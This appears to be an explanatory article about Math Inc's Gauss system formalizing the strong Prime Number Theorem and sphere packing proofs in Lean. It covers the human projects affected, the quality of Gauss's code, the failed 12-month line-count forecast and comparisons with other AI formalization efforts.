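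The copy of the blueprint in Prime Number Theorem And now uses the correct method for this theorem. A later proof still takes complex logarithms of both sides of an equation, but that is easy to fix because the proof needs only logarithmic derivatives. The logarithmic derivative of a product is the sum of the logarithmic derivatives of its factors, and this holds without choosing a branch of the logarithm.

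Mathlib now includes the Borel-Carathéodory theorem, probably through Radziwill's submission. Mathlib's proof is neater than the one in Math Inc's blueprint because it applies a standard result, the Schwarz lemma, to f/(2M − f). Mathlib also has a version for functions with f(0) ≠ 0, which makes the theorem easier to reuse.

PNT+ has apparently not announced its own finished proof of the strong form. The merge thread ended in October 2025, and the Zulip Chat Archive index has only a two-message thread called "Strong PNT" from February 2026. But the project was still active. One thread of tasks on explicit estimates has 213 messages, and in a January post on Lean Zulip (2026), Tao listed a complete proof of the Prime Number Theorem in arithmetic progressions among the project's achievements.

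The blueprint was therefore more useful to PNT+ than the Lean code. It gave volunteers a plan for proving the missing results in complex analysis, but they preferred to rewrite most of the formal proofs.

### Explicit and implicit goals

In the merge thread, Tao called the attempt an "accidental test case" of importing one formalization project into another with a very different style. PNT+ explicitly aimed to formalize several versions of the Prime Number Theorem. Tao thought it also had unstated goals for how the proofs were structured and how people produced them. Gauss achieved an explicit goal but not all of the unstated ones.

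Tao also posted on the social network Mathstodon around this time. Rute linked to the post in Poiroux's thread on September 14, but called it vague and wasn't sure it was about Gauss. Rute said the post mentions upstreaming to Mathlib, and guessed that Tao might also have disliked the comparison between three weeks and eighteen months.

In a 2026 keynote at Stanford, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao listed implicit goals such as finding the key difficulty, connecting a proof to earlier work and training the people who write it. Mathematicians rarely had to state these goals because they usually met them while solving the problem, but an AI system can produce a correct proof without meeting them. Tao considered current AI tools suitable for people who only want to know that a theorem is true. If they also want readable, reusable code, he would give AI only well-defined subtasks.

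He also described an "incentive gap". Mathematicians get credit for being first, so a messy formal proof can discourage others from writing a good one. Those who try anyway may be tempted to copy pieces of the messy one.

There is some sign of this in PNT+. Rossi asked whether the project still wanted its own proof, which is what we would expect if Tao is right. But volunteers still came forward after Gauss finished, and the new work on explicit estimates was competing for their time. PNT+ had also had quiet periods before Gauss, so it's hard to say how much the announcement contributed to the slow progress.

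By September 2026 Tao's concern had grown. Willison (2026) quotes his warning that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Researchers might then stop sharing promising ideas. PNT+ had published its goals and task lists for anyone to use.

In his May 2026 slides, Tao distinguished four levels of proof quality:

| Level | Main features | Tao's examples |
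|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Reusable, maintainable, broadly applicable and consistent in style | Mathlib, Bourbaki's textbooks |
| Publication | Carefully prepared for specific applications | PNT+, published papers |
| Prototype | Loosely organised, for rapid development | Tao's explicit estimates project, lecture notes |
| Bare proof | No control over structure; shows that a theorem is true or that people can formalize it | None given |

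Gauss's result seems closest to a bare proof on this scale, since PNT+ could not easily upstream the code, though Tao did not classify it himself. It is also somewhat like a prototype, because the detailed blueprint let people follow the argument and rework it.

In October 2025, Buzzard wrote in Kontorovich's merge thread that Math Inc was talking to several groups, including some working on mathematics he wanted in Mathlib. He was "genuinely scared" that such companies would prove useful theorems in poor code, write a blog post and move on. The community would then be "accumulating technical debt at a slightly alarming rate", meaning extra work for the people who later have to maintain or replace the code. The slow progress in PNT+ shows that this work can be hard to finish even with volunteers.

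Math Inc later supported work connected with PNT+. IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA, thanks the company for sponsoring Tao's explicit estimates project on its project page, *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*, but doesn't give an amount. According to the README of PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, the project began in the PNT+ repository, and its organisers started moving it to a separate one in August 2026.

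Loosely organised AI code is more acceptable in the project than in Mathlib, because the calculations are tedious, many intermediate results are not worth adding to that library, and Tao expected little competition with human-led projects. The strong theorem that Gauss formalised has unspecified constants, so it could not supply the explicit bounds the project needs. In May 2026, explicit zero-free regions were still on Tao's list of future goals.

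## What has Gauss done since, and have the company's forecasts held up?

Gauss has since completed a much larger proof with less human help, but Math Inc's forecast for the growth of formal code was far too high. In February 2026 the company and a team of mathematicians announced that Gauss had finished the Lean proof of a theorem about packing spheres in 8 dimensions and had then formalized the 24-dimensional version. By autumn, mathematicians were doing comparable work with general-purpose AI models, and the sphere packing team had decided to replace Gauss's 8-dimensional code.

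### The proof in dimension 8

The sphere packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal, non-overlapping balls can fill. Maryna Viazovska solved it in dimension 8 in 2016 and later won a Fields Medal. The densest arrangement there centres the balls on a regular set of points called the E8 lattice and fills π⁴/384 of space, or about 25%.

Her proof relies on a bound found by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. Take a smooth, rapidly decaying function f that is not zero everywhere. Suppose that f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ 1, and that its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Then the density of any packing is at most

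f(0)/f̂(0) × the volume of a ball of radius 1/2.

The proof is short when the centres of the balls form a lattice. We can scale the lattice so that the centres are at least 1 apart, and write V for the volume of space per centre. By the Poisson summation formula, the sum of f over the lattice equals 1/V times the sum of f̂ over a second, "dual" lattice. The first sum is at most f(0), because all its other terms are zero or negative. The second sum is at least f̂(0), because none of its terms are negative. Therefore 1/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0), and multiplying both sides by the volume of one ball gives the bound.

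Viazovska found a "magic" function for which the bound is exactly the density of E8. She built it from two functions, a and b, which are integrals of modular forms (highly symmetric functions of a complex variable). The Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b.

Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, started formalizing the proof with Viazovska in March 2024. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that their team had defined a and b in Lean before Gauss took over, but had not proved these two Fourier properties. The transform replaces z with −1/z, which turns a path from −1 to i into a curved path from 1 to i. The proof has to show that the integral along the curved path equals the integral along the path in the definition. Mathlib could do this for rectangles, but the paths here touch the real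 line, where the modular forms are not defined. Gauss solved the problem using the Poincaré lemma, which gives conditions under which an integral depends only on the endpoints of its path.

So Gauss was again filling a gap in Lean's complex analysis, as it had for the strong Prime Number Theorem. It completed the proof in five days. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, the team had estimated that dimension 8 would take another six months with existing tools. Comparing six months with five days is fairer than comparing eighteen months with three weeks, because the six months and the five days are both counted from the same code.

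### How the human team found out

According to the maintainers' account in the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, Jared Duker Lichtman of Math Inc contacted them in the autumn of 2025. By then, Gauss had filled 30 gaps in their code, including a version of a contour integral they had struggled with for months. Math Inc submitted some of these proofs to the project and then went quiet, and the team assumed the company had lost interest.

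More than two months later, on January 29, 2026, Jesse Han emailed Hariharan to suggest meeting in Pittsburgh. They met the next morning with Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's PhD supervisor. Han asked for help with dimension 24, and Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first. Han replied that Gauss had finished it.

The maintainers wrote that calling them shocked would be a "colossual understatement". In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, Hariharan said that the project belonged to his team, which had worked hard on it for two years. The team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization.

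Auguste Poiroux told the magazine that Math Inc was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it had concentrated on Gauss. He said the company then used dimension 8 as a test and was surprised to get a complete proof. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said. He understood why the silence might have looked like secrecy, and said the company would be more careful in future. That explains the slow work in the autumn, but not why nobody told the team that Gauss was about to attempt the rest of their project.

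The maintainers reviewed the code before agreeing to a joint announcement. They checked that Gauss had not changed their definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms, and they looked for tricks that could make Lean appear to accept a false proof. David Renshaw also ran `lean4checker`, a tool that rechecks compiled proofs.

### How big is the proof?

The published line counts look inconsistent because they describe different stages:

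| Stage | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Human project before Gauss finished dimension 8 | about 20,000 |
| Dimension 8 when Gauss finished | about 80,000 |
| Dimension 8 after a clean-up | about 60,000 |
| Whole formalization at its peak | 500,000 |
| Both dimensions, as released | about 200,000 |

Math Inc's announcement gives 70,000 lines as the starting point for dimension 24. That figure must include Gauss's work on dimension 8, since the human project had only about 20,000 lines. Poiroux put dimension 24 at about 120,000 lines, which roughly accounts for the rest of the total for both dimensions. In slides from April, the number theorist David Loeffler gave 200,000 lines for dimension 8 alone, later cut to 50,000. *Formalizing modular forms* (Loeffler, 2026) may have used the total for both dimensions.

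### Did Gauss need less help?

Math Inc gave Gauss less help than it had given with the strong Prime Number Theorem. In the Zulip thread *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), Poiroux wrote that this time the company had not adjusted the blueprint or provided any mathematical hints. People asked Gauss to update the code to a newer Lean version, reorganise it into modules and correct a tool for simplifying complex numbers, but did not tell it how. Poiroux merged the result with the latest version of the project himself and said some bad merges were his fault.

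But much of the help was already in the project. Viazovska had written the first version of the blueprint, and the team had spent nearly two years extending it and writing Lean code. Chris Birkbeck, a member of the team, thought people had written all the key definitions. He used OpenAI's Codex to list the new definitions in Gauss's code, and it found 161, mostly basic, such as a name for the right half of the complex plane. Gauss had also defined a more substantial concept, the width of a cusp, and proved some facts about it, though Mathlib already had a more general version.

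The dimension 24 formalization is better evidence that Gauss can work independently. Gauss had only the original paper, did its own literature searches, and finished in two weeks. In slides published by the Topos Institute (2026), the head of DARPA's expMath programme, which funds Gauss, qualified the progress of 2025 by noting that people had corrected the translations and elaborated the proof by hand. Nobody elaborated the proof for Gauss in dimension 24. However, the two solutions use similar methods, so Gauss could presumably reuse the existing code for sphere packings, modular forms and the Cohn-Elkies bound.

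### What happened to the code?

Gauss's code fell short of the project's goal of a readable, reusable library. In their joint paper with Poiroux, Hariharan and colleagues described proofs hundreds of lines long, repeated arguments, and many small definitions without supporting lemmas. Gauss had also proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, and special cases of results already in Mathlib. Cutting the proof from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than producing it.

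The paper left several jobs for later:

- bring the code up to Mathlib's standards;
- extend the argument about curved paths to a broader class of paths;
- work out how closely Gauss's proof follows the blueprint, and perhaps replace parts of it.

The blueprint uses Seewoo Lee's later, more algebraic proof of the final inequalities, so the formalization also does not check Viazovska's original argument in full.

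In April, Loeffler called the code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)". He also noted that it contained a complete proof that certain spaces of modular forms are finite-dimensional, a result he had so far only partly proved in Lean using his own method. The sphere-packing theorem did not need this result, but the blueprint had included it as a useful corollary.

By October the criticism was much harsher. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote that Math Inc had "tried to hijack" the project and, beyond demonstrating the technology, had "contributed nothing to mathematics". The team had found it easier to discard the code and redo the work, with plenty of help from AI. "Hijack" is a strong word given that the project had publicly invited AI companies to contribute, though the invitation hardly covered two months of silence. The decision to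 discard the code is more informative than the wording, because the team had spent months trying to use it.

Gauss therefore saved six months of verification, not library-building. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, still described the project as ongoing in September, seven months after the announcement. Hariharan now separates verification from library-building. The contents page of his August slides, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026), lists "Canonising a Verification" as the topic for sphere packing.

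### Other work by Gauss

In spring 2026 Gauss also formalized work on Erdős problem 1196. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with 4, 6 and 9. The problem asks whether, for every primitive set A of numbers that are at least x,

the sum of 1/(n log n) over all n in A is at most 1 + o(1)

as x tends to infinity. The first proof came from ChatGPT, which the amateur Liam Price had prompted, as Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* recounts. Lichtman, Tao, Price and five others then developed the ideas in a paper, which Tao announced in What's new's *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). Gauss produced one Lean formalization for the paper, and Codex produced another. This was a useful check on new mathematics, but the new idea did not come from Gauss, and a general coding agent could do the same kind of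 job.

Math Inc also released an open-source tool called OpenGauss, which Lichtman (2026) presented in a March talk in Cambridge, *Scaling up autoformalization*. The company has apparently not announced a Gauss proof larger than sphere packing since then. Lichtman has called for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, a public effort to formalize all known mathematics, which he compares to the Human Genome Project.

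### The 12-month forecast

In September 2025 Math Inc forecast that it would increase the total amount of formal code by two to three orders of magnitude within 12 months. If the starting total is Mathlib's 2 million lines, the target is 200 million to 2 billion lines. Including code outside Mathlib would raise the target.

Gauss did not come close. The strong Prime Number Theorem and both sphere packing proofs come to about 225,000 lines, roughly a tenth of one percent of the lower target. Even the whole field fell well short. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, surveyed the largest AI formalizations in late September. The main ones were:

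- Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines;
- the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, 1.2 million;
- ten research results from OpenAI, about 550,000.

With Gauss's proofs, these add up to about 15 million lines. Mathlib itself had grown to about 2.5 million. There were certainly other projects, but they would have had to total more than 180 million lines for the forecast to have been correct.

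The target looks less far-fetched now than it did in 2025. Claude wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days, and at that rate 200 million lines would take less than six months. Math Inc was right that AI would greatly increase the amount of formal code, but wrong about when this would happen and how much of the code it would produce itself.

Lichtman also claimed in his March talk that Gauss had scaled up code generation "by three orders of magnitude in the past year". Math Inc's published figures show a smaller increase. Its list of milestones runs from 3,500 lines in June 2025 to about 200,000 in February 2026, a factor of 57. Using the 500,000-line peak raises the factor to about 143. Lichtman may have been counting unpublished code.

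Line counts are a poor measure of progress. Gauss's clean-up of the sphere packing code removed 300,000 lines and improved the code, but it counts as a loss by the forecast's measure. The count also depends on what a proof assumes. One formalization of the unit distance disproof assumed two results from class field theory and needed about 33,000 lines, while the 1.2-million-line version proves everything from Lean's axioms.

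Repetition inflates the total further. Asher points out that the Fermat, unit distance and sphere packing projects each rebuilt background mathematics in incompatible forms. The Fermat proof often covers only the special cases it needs, which makes it hard for other projects to reuse.

Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of code. Avigad and colleagues support the goal but fear a rush towards it. They argue that a huge library nobody uses would waste money and could discourage people from doing the work properly.

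### What is "verified superintelligence"?

Math Inc's 2025 announcement presented the planned growth in formal code as a training ground for "verified superintelligence", which seems to mean an AI that is better than people at mathematics and whose results a program such as Lean can check. Poiroux told Scientific American that the long-term hope is that once the company's models understand all of mathematics, they can think about it "in a completely different way" and potentially "deliver entirely new results".

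Gauss's results are relevant to the "verified" part because they show that an AI system can turn long, advanced proofs into code that Lean accepts. For the sphere packing theorem in dimension 24, Gauss worked from a research paper. The results are not evidence of superintelligence, because people had already proved the strong Prime Number Theorem and both sphere packing theorems. They also don't show that training on formal code leads to superintelligence. Gauss improved a great deal between November 2025 and January 2026, but Math Inc has not published how.

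### How does Gauss compare with other systems?

For a few months, Gauss was probably ahead of the general-purpose models. In January 2026, Hariharan was using Claude, Gemini and GPT to prove individual results for the sphere packing project, while Gauss was finishing the entire project. In March, Lichtman described the 24-dimensional proof as the largest single Lean proof in history, but a larger one had appeared by the end of the summer.

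| System | Result | Main human input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss | Strong Prime Number Theorem | Detailed blueprint, corrections, PNT+ code | 3 weeks |
| Gauss | Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Existing blueprint and 20,000 lines of code | 5 days |
| Gauss | Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Original paper | 2 weeks |
| Claude | Fermat's Last Theorem | Occasional high-level instructions | 11 days |
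| Claude and GPT | A 145-page research paper | The paper, prompts and instruction files | about 36 hours |

Anthropic used a general-purpose internal model for the Fermat proof. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded using Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a graph of theorem statements and shows them what to prove next. Prove2Me plays much the same role as the dependency graph in a blueprint, but the agents did the planning. Human guidance consisted of remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

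A smaller Anthropic experiment is closer in subject to the strong Prime Number Theorem. Researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

The last row of the table comes from the mathematician Scott Armstrong, whose *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026) describes formalizing several papers and theorems about fluids and diffusion within two or three weeks, using $200 subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT. One agent plans the project and assigns work to up to twelve others. Cheap models write most of the Lean, about 80% of it correctly, and stronger ones fix the rest. Early on, the system writes the most important statements in Lean and "freezes" them, so no agent can later change a theorem to make it easier to prove.

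By November even this much organisation was often unnecessary. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, gave a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that needs no background beyond Mathlib. When the three started in February and March, they needed special workflows. Tao similarly observed in mid-2026 that AI was finishing his project's tasks within hours.

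Specialist companies still produce notable results. Axiom Math (2026) reported that its system, AxiomProver, had formalized a new theorem related to Artin's conjecture on primitive roots. The next day, the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used the theorem to make further progress on the conjecture. Gauss's largest proofs, by contrast, confirmed theorems that nobody seriously doubted.

These systems are hard to rank because they worked on different theorems with different amounts of help. In late 2025, the sphere packing team tried to arrange a fairer test, in which several companies' systems would attempt the same three tasks with the same background material and a time limit. Only one company was willing and able to take part, and the team postponed the test.

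*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026), a newer benchmark, offers a common set of 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians wrote and checked each target statement in Lean. The AI system gets the informal proof but has to build any missing definitions and lemmas. The success of the frontier models tested depended less on the area of mathematics than on how well they built this missing material. For the dimension 8 proof, people had already written most of the definitions for Gauss.
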